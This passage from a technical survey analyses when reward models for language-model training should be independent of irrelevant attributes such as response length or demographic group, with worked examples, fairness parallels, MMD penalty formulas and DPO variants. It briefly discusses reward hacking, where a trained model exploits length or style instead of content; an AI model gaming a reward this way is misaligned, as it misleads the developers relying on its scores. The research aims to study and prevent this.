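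These results all show that invariance implies independence, but not the reverse. A reward that fails the correct test cannot be invariant, but one that passes may still depend on length. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions puts a lower bound on the share of texts whose score would stay the same if Z changed. For example, suppose a score is either high or low, and half of the responses score high at each length. The share of responses whose score would stay the same if their length changed could then be anything from 0% to 100%. Veitch and colleagues accept this gap as a limit of observational data and regard the independence condition as, in a sense, the closest available proxy for invariance.

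### Two worked cases

Let Q be 1 if a response's content is good and 0 if it is bad, and let Z be 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. Length does not influence Q in either of the following datasets, so the ideal reward r = Q is invariant to length.

In the first dataset, the text comes before the label. Q and Z are independent fair coin flips. A judge chooses a response with probability 0.9 if it is long and has good content, 0.5 if it has only one of these advantages, and 0.1 if it has neither. Out of 100 responses of each kind, the judge chooses 90 that are long and good, 50 that are long and bad, 50 that are short and good, and 10 that are short and bad. Among the chosen responses, 90 of the 140 long ones (64%) have good content, compared with 50 of the 60 short ones (83%).

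In the second dataset the label comes first. A fair coin decides whether a response is to be good or bad, and a writer then produces the text. Given the label, Q and Z each match it with probability 0.8, independently of each other. A prompt that usually draws out better content and longer answers would work this way. Of 200 responses labeled "chosen", 128 are long and good, 32 are short and good, 32 are long and bad, and 8 are short and bad. For the 200 rejected responses the counts are reversed, so 128 are short and bad and 8 are long and good.

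| Responses | Share with good content, text first | Share with good content, label first |
|---|---|---|
| All long | 50% | 68% |
| All short | 50% | 32% |
| Long, chosen | 64% | 80% |
| Short, chosen | 83% | 80% |
| Long, rejected | 17% | 20% |
| Short, rejected | 36% | 20% |

In the text-first data, the ideal reward passes the marginal test but fails the label-conditional one. A short winner won despite the judge's preference for length, so it is more likely to have good content. In the label-first data, the ideal reward fails the marginal test because a long response is more likely to be one the writer meant to be good. It passes the label-conditional test because, given the writer's intention, length provides no further information about the content.

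An analyst who applies the wrong test would try to correct a reward that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose the analyst compares only average scores and may add a bonus or penalty for length. On the text-first data, the averages agree within each label if the reward is Q + 0.19Z, because short responses lead by 19 points in both the chosen and the rejected group. This adds a bonus for length that the original reward did not have. On the label-first data, the averages agree across all responses if the reward is Q − 0.36Z, which penalizes length. Full independence would also require the rest of the distributions to match, and a model in training might achieve that by relying less on Q. Veitch and colleagues warn that the mismatched condition may not encourage invariance, or may discard more information than necessary.

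Balancing the data can also change which condition applies, because it selects on length and label together. The text-first dataset has 140 long winners, 60 short winners, 60 long losers and 140 short losers. If a curator keeps a random 60 from each group, length no longer predicts the label. But good content now occurs in 40% of the long responses and 60% of the short ones, so the ideal reward fails the marginal test. It also still fails the label-conditional test, because random deletion within a group does not change the share of good content in that group. This case is the last row of the earlier table, where the data are filtered after length has influenced the judge.

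### Why a useful score cannot meet both conditions

In each case the ideal reward passed one test and failed the other. For a binary label, no score can pass both tests if length predicts the label and the score does too. To prove this, pick any threshold t and define

a = P(r > t | L = 1), b = P(r > t | L = 0), p(z) = P(L = 1 | Z = z).

Suppose the score satisfies the label-conditional condition. Then a and b are the same at every length, and the share of responses of length z that score above t is

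P(r > t | Z = z) = a·p(z) + b·(1 − p(z)) = b + (a − b)·p(z).

If the score also satisfies the marginal condition, this share is the same for any two lengths z and z′, so

(a − b)·(p(z) − p(z′)) = 0.

Either p(z) is the same at every length, in which case Z is independent of L, or a = b. In the second case, a = b holds at every threshold because t was arbitrary. Chosen and rejected responses then have the same score distribution, so the score carries no information about the label.

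The formula also shows how far a score that meets the label-conditional condition is from meeting the marginal one. In the label-first case, a = 0.8, b = 0.2, and long and short responses win 80% and 20% of the time, so the gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the difference between 68% and 32%. Many real datasets favor long responses less strongly. If long responses won 60% of the time and short ones 40%, the gap for the same reward would be 0.12, and enforcing the wrong condition would do less damage.

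The proof depends on the label having only two values. Suppose judges also record ties, half of the long responses win and half lose, and all the short ones tie. A reward that is high for 90% of wins, 50% of ties and 10% of losses is high for half of the responses at each length. It meets both conditions even though length and reward are each informative about the label. Training usually uses only which response won, so this exception seldom helps in practice.

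### The same conditions in research on fairness

Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination arrived at the same two conditions. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, Z is the applicant's ethnic group and L is whether the loan would be repaid. Demographic parity requires the scores to have the same distribution in every group, which is marginal independence. Equalized odds requires this separately among people who would repay and people who would not, which is label-conditional independence. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have received the same score as a member of another group, which is counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues note that, by their theorem, counterfactual fairness implies either demographic parity or equalized odds, depending on the causal structure. They suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness as fundamental and derive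 the other two from it, but leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends the idea to three common sources of bias and adds a third criterion, calibration. A calibrated score has the same meaning in every group, so once the score is known, knowing the group doesn't help predict the label (L ⟂ Z | r).

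Their first source is measurement error. A tool for predicting reoffending learns from crimes that the police recorded and the courts prosecuted, not from all crimes committed. In the example, race affects whether a crime enters the record but not whether a person commits one. The path from the invariant part to race is V → true label → recorded label ← Z. The recorded label is a collider on this path, so a counterfactually fair score satisfies demographic parity.

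The second source is selection on the label. Laboratory results exist only for patients who were tested, and both disease and social position affect who gets tested. The open path between V and Z runs through the label, so the independence condition is equalized odds.

The third source is selection on the predictors, as when financial history and ethnicity both influence who applies to a particular bank. This selection links V to Z by a path that conditioning on the label does not block, so neither demographic parity nor equalized odds follows. Calibration does follow if the score retains everything in V that bears on the label, because the label is independent of the group given V. Without that condition it can fail. A constant score, for example, is counterfactually fair but is not calibrated whenever group and label are associated.

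Something similar can happen in preference data before a judge sees any answers. Suppose developers discard answers that look careless, but apply the rule more strictly to short answers. Quality and length then both affect which answers the judge sees, so an invariant reward would generally meet neither condition.

Anthis and Veitch tested the correspondence on a dataset of American incomes with a simulated protected group. They introduced each source of bias in turn and built a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair by averaging an ordinary model's predictions over both possible group memberships. For each source, the gap on the criterion they predicted would hold was close to zero: 0.0005 for demographic parity under measurement error, 0.0021 for equalized odds under selection on the label, and 0.0040 for calibration under selection on the predictors. Gaps on the other criteria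 ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. Because the test starts from a predictor designed to be fair, it does not show that training a model to satisfy the predicted criterion would make it fair.

Anthis and Veitch do claim the converse, that a score meeting the matching criterion is counterfactually fair. To show this, they assume faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that happen to cancel exactly. The usual defense of this assumption is that exact cancellation is rare in nature. Fawkes and Evans use the same kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Among all discrete models that satisfy the independence conditions, those with an invariant outcome make up a vanishing share, so independence alone is poor evidence of invariance. The disagreement matters for reward models because training can optimize for independence directly. A penalty on the association between score and length rewards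 effects that offset each other, so faithfulness is harder to defend for a reward model trained this way than for a process that nobody optimized.

### Which case a biased judge resembles

Much of the concern about length in reward models is that judges prefer long answers for no good reason. Wang and colleagues draw a graph of this bias. The text determines a true reward, the true reward influences the label L, and a separate arrow from length Z to L represents the judge's bias. The invariant part and length meet only at the label, so they conclude that an invariant reward must satisfy r ⟂ Z. This graph has the structure of measurement error, with an unbiased judge's verdict in place of the crimes actually committed. The first worked case has the same structure.

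A judge perceives length only by reading the text, so the path could fairly be drawn through the text, as Z → B → L. This changes nothing, since both versions of the path end at L, where they meet the arrow from V. The label-conditional condition for purely spurious associations does not apply, even if a taste for length is considered a spurious influence. That condition assumes that length has no effect on the verdict and that the association comes from selection alone, but here length has changed the verdict. Wang and colleagues also tried applying the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, which their graph does not imply. They justify this version by the practical interest in generating chosen responses.

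Some graphs in this literature don't show whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the content of a prompt and response into factors that determine the true reward and factors, such as length and style, that do not. It attributes reward hacking to an arrow from the second group to the predicted reward, and aims for a reward that is insensitive to that group. Its graph describes what goes wrong inside a trained model but omits how length came to be associated with the label in the data, which one needs to know to derive an independence condition.

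So when the judge is biased and the data is unfiltered, the marginal condition is the right one, even if a hidden common cause, such as the judges' expertise, affects both length and verdict. Filtering the data after the judging changes which condition is right, as the balanced dataset showed.

Length and quality may also share a cause, and this is probably common. Some datasets collect responses from many language models, and a stronger model may write answers that are more accurate and longer. The path V ← model → Z is then open and does not pass through the label. Good content will be more frequent among long responses even though length contributes nothing to it, so the ideal reward will fail the marginal test. Holding the label fixed does not help either. Veitch and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their theory, which requires the invariant part of the text to be statistically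 independent of Z in the data. They write that when the two are dependent, the method is too conservative and discards useful information.

If the dataset records the common cause, one can condition on it. For example, when a dataset lists which model wrote each response, one would require score to be independent of length among each model's responses, in line with the adjustment rule of Fawkes and Evans and the toy photographs of Kaur and colleagues. The prompt is another common cause. Hard questions tend to draw longer answers and more mistakes, so long answers may be worse on average across prompts even if their length doesn't make them worse. Every preference dataset records the prompt, and the two responses in a pair share it.

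## Applying the conditions to pairs of responses

The theorem of Veitch and colleagues covers one text with one label, while a preference label compares two texts. Wang and colleagues applied the theorem to reward models, but their graph also contains only one text. Neither paper works out the conditions for pairs, so the extension below is an inference from their graphs and the Bradley–Terry loss, except where a source is named. The numerical examples are illustrations.

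### Two texts and a biased judge

Wang and colleagues derive the marginal condition from the graph described earlier, in which an arrow from Z to L represents the judge's bias. In the derivation, they mistakenly name N, the part with no effect on the label, as the part independent of Z. Z may well influence N, as it does when a writer pads an answer to reach a word count. The argument holds for V, which is evidently the part they meant.

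In a pair, each response has its own invariant part, V₁ or V₂, and its own length, Z₁ or Z₂. All four influence the verdict L. If we ignore the prompt for now, every path from V₁ to Z₁ passes through L with both arrows pointing into it, so L is a collider and blocks the path. The direct arrow from Z to L only adds another arrow into that collider, so the marginal condition still holds.

The marginal condition holds only if the responses are not separated by preference label, so the pool must contain both the winner and the loser of each pair. Wang and colleagues' main method meets this requirement because it groups all responses by length and compares the groups' score distributions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* adopts the same condition and cites Veitch and colleagues for it.

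The version that Wang and colleagues call conditional does sort the responses by verdict, because it applies the penalty separately to the chosen and the rejected ones. They use it because they are interested in generating chosen responses, a reason that does not come from the graph. That reason is also weak in practice, because the responses a language model writes during reinforcement learning have not been compared with anything and so are neither chosen nor rejected.

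Suppose, for example, that content is good or bad and length is long or short, independently and with equal probability. A judge gives one point for good content and one for being long, picks the response with more points, and flips a coin if they tie. Then 64% of the long winners and 80% of the short winners have good content. A reward that depends only on content therefore passes the marginal test but fails the split test, as it did in the single-text example.

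### "Chosen" as a verdict and as an instruction

In text-first data, "chosen" describes a comparison, and the same response may win against one rival and lose against another. Suppose the judge from the example compares the same set of responses with different rivals. If every rival is short and bad, 50% of the long winners and 67% of the short ones have good content. If every rival is short and good, the figures are 67% and 100%. The gap doubles from 17 to 33 points although the responses are identical. The marginal test on these responses gives the same result in both cases, because half of the long responses and half of the short ones have good content.

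A penalty within the chosen group depends partly on how the developers paired the responses, so two datasets with the same texts and the same judge but different pairings could push a reward model in different directions.

In label-first data, "chosen" can describe a single response. RLCD marks a response as chosen because it answers the positive prompt, and it would still be chosen if it were paired with a different response. Each response therefore has its own label, assigned before the text was written, so the single-text theorem applies to each response separately and splitting by label is correct. Wang and colleagues introduced this split for practical reasons, and it has a causal justification, but for a different kind of data than their graph describes. This justification fails when several writers are ranked, because the middle writer's responses are chosen in some pairs and rejected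 in others.

Edited pairs combine the two meanings. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which introduced Crome, uses a language model to improve a rejected answer or degrade a chosen one, and labels the new pair accordingly. The edited answer's label comes from the instruction given to the editor, while the original's label comes from an earlier comparison with an answer that is no longer in the pair. A penalty within the "chosen" group would therefore pool improved answers with answers that won an earlier comparison.

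The method also includes tied pairs, because irrelevant attributes may still correlate with the better answer after editing. It takes two answers to one query, places them under an unrelated query, and labels them a tie. If a model has learned to reward bullet points, these pairs are meant to teach it that bullet points are worth nothing when the content is off topic. Neither answer in a tied pair is chosen, so a split into chosen and rejected answers could not include them.

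### Scores that shift from prompt to prompt

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove in *Poolwise* that it also doesn't change pairwise accuracy or the ranking of responses to each prompt. But it can change a penalty on pooled scores.

Suppose prompt A asks for the capital of a country and has two short responses, while prompt B asks for an essay and has two long ones. Each pair has scores 1 and 0, so the loss is 0.31 on each pair and the scores have the same distribution at both lengths. Adding 3 to both scores for prompt B changes neither the loss nor the responses that best-of-N sampling would pick. But long responses now score 3 and 4 while short ones score 0 and 1, so a penalty on the dependence between score and length, pooled across prompts, goes from zero to large. Computing the penalty separately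 for winners and losers does not help, because the long winner still scores 3 points more than the short winner.

Changing the length of a response to a given prompt does not change the constant, so the shift adds no preference for length, and the shifted reward is invariant whenever the original one is. The pooled test fails because the constant depends on the prompt and the prompt is associated with length.

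The reverse error is more serious because a reward that favors length can pass. In the following example, all responses are equally good and the reward gives long responses 1 point.

| Prompt | Lengths of the two responses | Scores | Constant added | New scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | long, long | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | long, short | 1, 0 | 1 | 2, 1 |
| C | long, short | 1, 0 | 1 | 2, 1 |
| D | short, short | 0, 0 | 2 | 2, 2 |

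Before the shift, every long response scores 1 and every short one scores 0. Afterwards, the long responses score 1, 1, 2 and 2, and so do the short ones. The marginal condition now holds exactly, but the long response still scores one point higher whenever a long and a short response are compared. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't depend on the constants, so training with a pooled penalty could reduce the penalty by shifting them and leave the bias in place.

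How much this can happen in real reward models depends on how much their scores vary between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. Some of the variation between prompts comes from the responses rather than the prompts themselves, since scores still clustered considerably by original prompt when they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction before scoring. Either way, a large part of the variation that a pooled penalty would compare is absent from the human ratings.

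Veitch and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their classifiers. A classifier computes one raw number, or logit, for each label and turns these numbers into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They noted this extra, irrelevant degree of freedom and therefore computed their penalty on the log probabilities.

Developers could also determine the constants with other data. They could train on ratings, which requires the model to match the average rating of each prompt's responses as well as the gaps between them. They could also collect comparisons between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to a single prompt, and argues that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which would make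 the labels more reliable. But when a judge compares a short factual answer with a long essay, a preference for length can influence the verdict, along with every other difference between the two prompts.

### Conditions on score differences

A simpler solution is to penalize the difference between the two scores, D = r(X₁) − r(X₂), with the two responses in random order. The loss determines this difference, and any constant added to both scores for a prompt cancels. Penalizing D serves the goal equally well. If D stays the same when only the length of X₁ changes, then so does r(X₁), because X₂ has not changed.

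We can now treat the whole pair as one text, with (V₁, V₂) as its invariant part and (Z₁, Z₂) as its irrelevant attribute. For unfiltered text-first data, L is again a collider and an invariant reward satisfies

D ⟂ (Z₁, Z₂).

For label-first data, L records which of the two responses was meant to be better, and the condition is

D ⟂ (Z₁, Z₂) | L.

Under the text-first condition, the average of D is the same at every combination of lengths. If the order of the two responses is random, that average must be zero, because exchanging the responses reverses the sign of D. The longer response should therefore have no lead over the shorter one on average.

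The random order matters because preference files usually store the chosen response first. Subtracting the second score from the first then gives the margin r(X⁺) − r(X⁻), which conditions on the label by accident. With the judge who awards a point for length, a reward that depends only on content has an average margin of 0.14 when the winner is longer, 0.5 when the lengths are equal, and 1 when the winner is shorter. A shorter response can win only if its content is better. In random order, the average difference is zero in all three cases. A penalty on the margin would therefore distort an ideal reward on text-first data, but is the right penalty for label-first data.

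One use of the margin does not depend on causal direction. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen response to neutralize its formatting, verbosity or tone while preserving the content, then measures how much the margin changes and whether the preference flips. The rejected response stays the same, so its score cancels from the change in the margin, as does any constant for the prompt. The change is therefore the difference in score between two versions of one response, which directly approximates the definition of invariance, though the quality of the approximation depends on the quality of the rewriting.

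Taking differences removes information that some developers need. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, then kept the 30% of responses with the highest resulting scores across all prompts. On the older HelpSteer dataset, this lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt-level part of the scores therefore contained useful information, even though the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine it. Developers who filter training data with a reward model need that information. Best-of-N sampling does not use it, and in reinforcement learning a constant for each prompt does not change which language model is best. A developer who needs scores for both purposes can compute the penalty on differences without subtracting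 anything from the scores themselves.

### Prompts that influence both content and length

The marginal condition assumes that V and Z have no common cause, but in preference data the prompt is nearly always a common cause. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of topic and tone. Professional questions tend to get formal answers, so a dataset may contain almost no informal answers to them. The prompt also affects length, since a request for an essay gets a much longer answer than a request for a date.

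Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. Of the responses to easy prompts, 75% are short and 80% have good content. Of the responses to hard prompts, 25% are short and 40% have good content. Among responses to the same kind of prompt, length and content are unrelated. When all the responses are pooled, however, 70% of short ones have good content, compared with 50% of long ones. A reward that depends only on content therefore fails the marginal test on the pooled responses, and a penalty for failing would push it toward a bonus for length or toward ignoring content. Splitting the pool by label does not close the path through the prompt.

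Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their theory. Most preference data consists of answers to questions, and they name question answering among the more complicated cases where it is not obvious how to apply their ideas.

The prompt is recorded, so we can hold it fixed. For text-first data the condition becomes r ⟂ Z among responses to the same prompt, and for label-first data it becomes r ⟂ Z among responses with the same prompt and the same label. These conditions are hard to check in practice because a typical dataset has two responses per prompt, far too few to compare score distributions at different lengths.

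Score differences are a partial substitute. If the two responses to a prompt come from the same source, and length and content are unrelated within each prompt, the average of D is zero for every prompt and therefore for any mixture of prompts. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the longer response has no average lead. But the full distribution of D may still vary with length. Factual questions may produce one right and one wrong answer of similar length, with scores far apart, while creative prompts produce stories of very different lengths with similar scores. Pairs with a large gap in length would then have smaller score differences, even under an ideal reward. This would affect a penalty that compares whole distributions, but not one that compares only averages.

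Differencing also doesn't remove a common cause that varies within the pair. If a large model wrote one response and a small model the other, and the large model writes better and longer answers, the longer response will have the higher score under an ideal reward. To remove this effect, one would have to compare pairs with the same two writers, which leaves little variation in relative length if one of them always writes more.

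The size of the problem probably differs between datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 26% of the variation in human ratings on HelpSteer lay between prompts, compared with about zero on HelpSteer2. Answer quality is therefore clearly associated with the prompt in HelpSteer. In HelpSteer2, average quality hardly differs by prompt, so an ideal reward might pass the pooled test even if the prompt strongly affects length. The datasets differ in the source of the responses, the raters and the rating procedure, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not tell which difference explains the gap.

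### Attributes that belong to the prompt

So far Z has been a property of the response, but some attributes that should not matter are properties of the prompt, such as the race or gender of a person it mentions. Wang and colleagues study this using 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that contain demographic terms, which they sort into 60 groups by age, gender and race. They also use prompts that contain a movie, restaurant or shoe review, with "positive" and "negative" as the two responses. In these, the irrelevant attribute is whether the review mentions a certain topic, such as food.

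Both responses in a pair have the same prompt and therefore the same value of Z. Each value of Z then has exactly as many chosen responses as rejected ones, and Z cannot predict the mark. This removes the conflict between the two conditions. If a is the share of chosen responses that score above some threshold, b is the share of rejected ones that do, and both are the same at every value of Z, then

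P(r > t | Z = z) = ½a + ½b,

which does not depend on z. Label-conditional independence thus implies marginal independence. The reverse is not true. Suppose that a reward scores chosen responses 1 and rejected ones 0 for one group, and does the opposite for another. Half of the responses score 1 in each group, so the marginal condition holds, although the reward is always right for the first group and always wrong for the second.

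The marginal condition is therefore nearly useless in the review data. Suppose a reward scores "positive" 1 and "negative" 0 whenever the review mentions food, and is correct otherwise. Every prompt still has one response that scores 1 and one that scores 0, so the marginal test misses the error. The label-conditional test detects it if the data include negative reviews that mention food, because the chosen responses to those reviews score 0. A correct reward passes both tests because it always gives the chosen response a score of 1.

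The label-conditional test is stronger than the marginal one, but it is not always better. Suppose each prompt describes a creditworthy loan applicant and the two responses are to approve or deny the loan. The ideal reward is 1 for approval and 0 for denial. A biased judge chooses approval for 80% of the applicants from one group and 50% from another. The ideal reward passes the marginal test but fails the label-conditional one, because 80% of chosen responses score 1 in the first group and only 50% do in the second. This case differs from the food reviews because the group influenced the judge's verdicts, whereas the reviews got their labels from ratings that took no account of the topic of interest.

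An attribute of the prompt can influence a verdict only by changing which response looks better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that if a prompt feature adds the same amount to the reward of both responses, it cancels from the comparison and can be ignored. They argue that this is rare. For example, the best level of conciseness is higher for summaries than for creative writing, so the type of task changes the value of a short answer.

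Comparing average scores between groups of prompts can be misleading. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) defines group fairness for reward models as approximately equal average rewards across social groups, where each group has its own distribution of prompts. A model may fail this test because one group asks harder questions, or because its rewards include a constant for each prompt that never affects the choice between two responses. It may also pass while favoring denial for one group and approval for another.

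Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, avoid the constants by working with score differences. They require the average probability that the reward model assigns to the human-preferred response, σ(r(X⁺) − r(X⁻)), to be the same for every demographic group. They call this demographic parity, which is the fairness literature's name for marginal independence. But the formula always puts the preferred response first, which fixes the label, so the requirement is closer to a label-conditional one. The model must agree with the human labels equally well for each group.

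Such a requirement can preserve a bias in the judges' verdicts. If judges always approve loans for one group and always deny them for another, a reward model that reproduces their verdicts agrees with them perfectly in each group and meets the requirement, while the ideal reward violates it because it agrees with them in only one group. Choi and colleagues report that their constraints reduced demographic bias in the output of several language models, so this extreme case may be uncommon, but the constraint does not protect against unfairness that comes from the labels themselves.

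Random order does not help with an attribute of the prompt, because the average of D is then zero in every group whatever the reward does. The responses must instead be ordered by their content, without using the verdict. In the loan example, D is then the score for approval minus the score for denial, and an unbiased reward should give it the same distribution in every group of comparable applicants. The decision questions that Wang and colleagues use to test for discrimination would allow this, because "yes" always means a good outcome for the person. Wang and colleagues also suggest filling the same question with different ages, races and genders, which makes the applicants comparable by design. Open-ended answers usually have no such ordering, so someone has to decide what makes one answer more favorable to the person than another.

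## Enforcing the condition during training

At each training step, a reward model scores a batch of responses. A developer who knows which independence condition applies can measure how far these scores are from meeting it and add the result to the Bradley–Terry loss as a penalty. Veitch et al. and Wang et al. both measure the violation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions.

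### Measuring the distance between two groups of scores

Comparing average scores is not enough to test independence. Long and short responses could have the same average while the long ones vary much more. MMD instead compares the averages of many smooth functions of the score and takes the largest difference between the groups. A kernel, which is a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two scores are, determines which functions count. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

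k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2h²),

which equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets the scale on which two scores count as different.

The largest difference has a simple formula. If r and r′ are two random scores from one group and s and s′ are two from the other, then

MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(r, s)].

This is the similarity within the groups minus the similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Like Wang and colleagues, we use the squared distance as the penalty.

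Replacing each expectation with a batch average gives an estimate of MMD². Suppose two long responses score 2 and 1, two short ones score 1 and 0, and h = 1. Scores one point apart have a similarity of 0.607, and scores two points apart have 0.135. The average similarity over all four combinations is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607) / 4 = 0.803 within each group and (0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607) / 4 = 0.587 between the groups. The estimate is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.43.

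These averages include comparisons of each response with itself, which inflate the estimate when groups are small. Without them, the estimate falls to about 0.04. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) is the source of the estimator that Veitch and colleagues use, and it gives both versions.

The bandwidth matters as well. In the second row of this table, the two groups have the same average but different spreads.

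| Long scores | Short scores | MMD², h = 1 | MMD², h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| 3, −3 | 1, −1 | 0.93 | 0.004 |

The narrow kernel penalizes the difference in spread more than the wide kernel does. When h is large compared with the differences between scores, MMD² is approximately the squared difference in averages divided by h². Veitch and colleagues set the bandwidth to 10, so their penalty probably responded mainly to averages when the log probabilities they compared were within a few points of each other. This can be an advantage for preference pairs, because the prompt can make the spread of scores vary with length even under an ideal reward.

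### The loss and one training step

For an attribute with two values, the penalty for the marginal condition is

MMD²(P(r | Z = 0), P(r | Z = 1)),

and the penalty for the label-conditional one is

To encourage the reward r to be independent of Z given the label L, training can penalize MMD²(P(r | Z = 0, L = 0), P(r | Z = 1, L = 0)) + MMD²(P(r | Z = 0, L = 1), P(r | Z = 1, L = 1)).

Each is zero exactly when its condition holds. Length has many values, so Wang and colleagues divide responses into M bins by length and compare every bin with every other. Their full loss is the average over pairs of

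−log σ(r(X⁺) − r(X⁻))

plus λ times the sum of MMD²(Pₘ(r), Pₘ′(r)) over all bins m and m′, where Pₘ(r) is the distribution of scores in bin m. The weight λ sets how much accuracy on the labels the developer will give up for a smaller violation. Wang and colleagues introduce the condition for an internal representation of the text, but the loss applies the penalty to the score itself. This is the weaker requirement, since any score computed from a representation that is independent of length is also independent of length.

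Here is one step with four pairs and two length bins, using h = 1 and λ = 1.

| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | long, scores 2 | short, scores 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | long, scores 2 | short, scores 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | short, scores 1 | long, scores 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | short, scores 1 | long, scores 0 | 0.31 |

The average Bradley–Terry loss is 0.36. For the marginal penalty, we pool winners and losers, so the long bin holds the scores 2, 2, 1 and 0 and the short bin holds 0, 1, 1 and 1. The MMD² between the two bins is 0.20, so the total loss is 0.56.

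For the label-conditional penalty, we first split the batch by label. The chosen long responses score 2 and 2 and the chosen short ones score 1 and 1, which gives a penalty of 0.79. The rejected responses score 0 and 1 at both lengths, so their penalty is 0. Adding the Bradley–Terry loss brings the total to 1.15. We then compute the gradient of this total and update the model's parameters to lower it. In this batch, the penalty pushes the scores of the chosen long responses down and those of the chosen short ones up, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss pushes all four up.

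We can also apply the penalty to score differences, which removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. For text-first data, let the lead be the longer response's score minus the shorter one's. An invariant reward should have leads that are symmetric around zero, with a lead of 2 as common as a lead of −2. This holds even if score differences are larger for some prompts, as long as both responses to a prompt come from the same source and length is unrelated to content within each prompt. The leads in this batch are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and MMD² between them and their mirror image (−2, −1, 0 and 1) is 0.12. For label-first data, we compare the winner's margins when it is longer (2 and 1) with its margins when it is shorter (0 and 1), which gives an MMD² of 0.43, as in the earlier example.

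### Small bins and noisy penalties

Veitch and colleagues trained with batches of 1,024 texts and tried weights from 0 to 128. In their experiments on product reviews, the attribute Z and the label each had two values, so the groups were large. Even when they made the label equal Z in only 30% of cases, the smallest of the four groups had about 154 texts per batch.

Wang and colleagues' length experiments had far fewer responses in each group. They used 10, 20 or 30 length bins, penalty weights from 0.1 to 100, and a batch size of 128, with 16 on each GPU. If the batch size counts pairs, a batch has 256 responses, or 32 per GPU. They do not specify whether they computed the penalty over the whole batch or separately on each GPU. The table assumes that each bin holds the same number of responses.

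| Length bins | Responses per bin, whole batch | Whole batch, split by label | Responses per bin, one GPU | One GPU, split by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.6 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The split halves every bin, so the label-conditional penalty is noisier for a given batch size. Suppose length has no effect and scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. With h = 1, the MMD² estimate that includes self-comparisons averages 0.85/n for two bins of n responses each, or 0.20 at 4.3 responses per bin. If one bin's scores were actually a full standard deviation higher, the true MMD² would be only 0.18, so the noise can be larger than the effect the penalty is meant to remove.

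A penalty computed on small bins also rewards the model for compressing its scores, whether or not they depend on length, because the excess of 0.85/n shrinks as the scores move closer together. Omitting the self-comparisons removes the excess on average, but the estimate for any single batch is still unreliable.

The number of bins also affects how strong the penalty is for a given λ. The penalty is a sum over pairs of bins, and there are 45 pairs with ten bins and 435 with thirty. If the typical distance between bins stays the same, the penalty is therefore almost ten times as strong with thirty bins. This makes it sensible to vary the number of bins and λ together, as Wang and colleagues did. They also grouped similar demographic terms, partly to stabilize training.

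Bins aren't needed with kernel measures of dependence that accept a continuous Z, such as the one Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) use in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*. Roughly, these test whether responses of similar length have more similar scores than responses of different lengths.

The suitable weight also depends on which condition the penalty enforces. In their review experiments, Wang and colleagues used weights of 0.1 to 0.3 for the penalty split by label and 0.5 to 3 for the pooled one. The pooled penalty may have needed larger weights because both answers to a review fall in the same group, which left it little to act on.

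### The version for direct preference optimization

Although direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model, it has an implicit reward,

r(X) = β log [π(X) / π₀(X)],

where π(X) is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π₀(X) is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant. Wang and colleagues put this reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and add an MMD penalty across length bins. However, they compute the penalty on the ratio π(X)/π₀(X) instead of its logarithm. The two are independent of length in exactly the same cases, but they behave differently in training. Log ratios of 3 and −3 correspond to ratios of about 20 and 0.05, so a few responses with very high ratios can dominate the estimate.

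DPO partly solves the problem of arbitrary constants. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to 1, so training cannot add a constant to every reward for that prompt. But the overall level of the rewards still differs between prompts, so pooling rewards across prompts still mixes differences between prompts with differences in length.

### Enforcing independence without naming the attribute

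Unlike an MMD penalty, CausalRM, introduced in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, does not require the developer to choose Z beforehand. A language model turns the prompt and response into a vector, and an encoder converts this vector into two shorter ones. The first, with 128 numbers, is meant to contain whatever determines the reward, and the second, with 512, is meant to contain everything irrelevant to it, such as length and flattery. A linear layer computes the reward from the first vector only.

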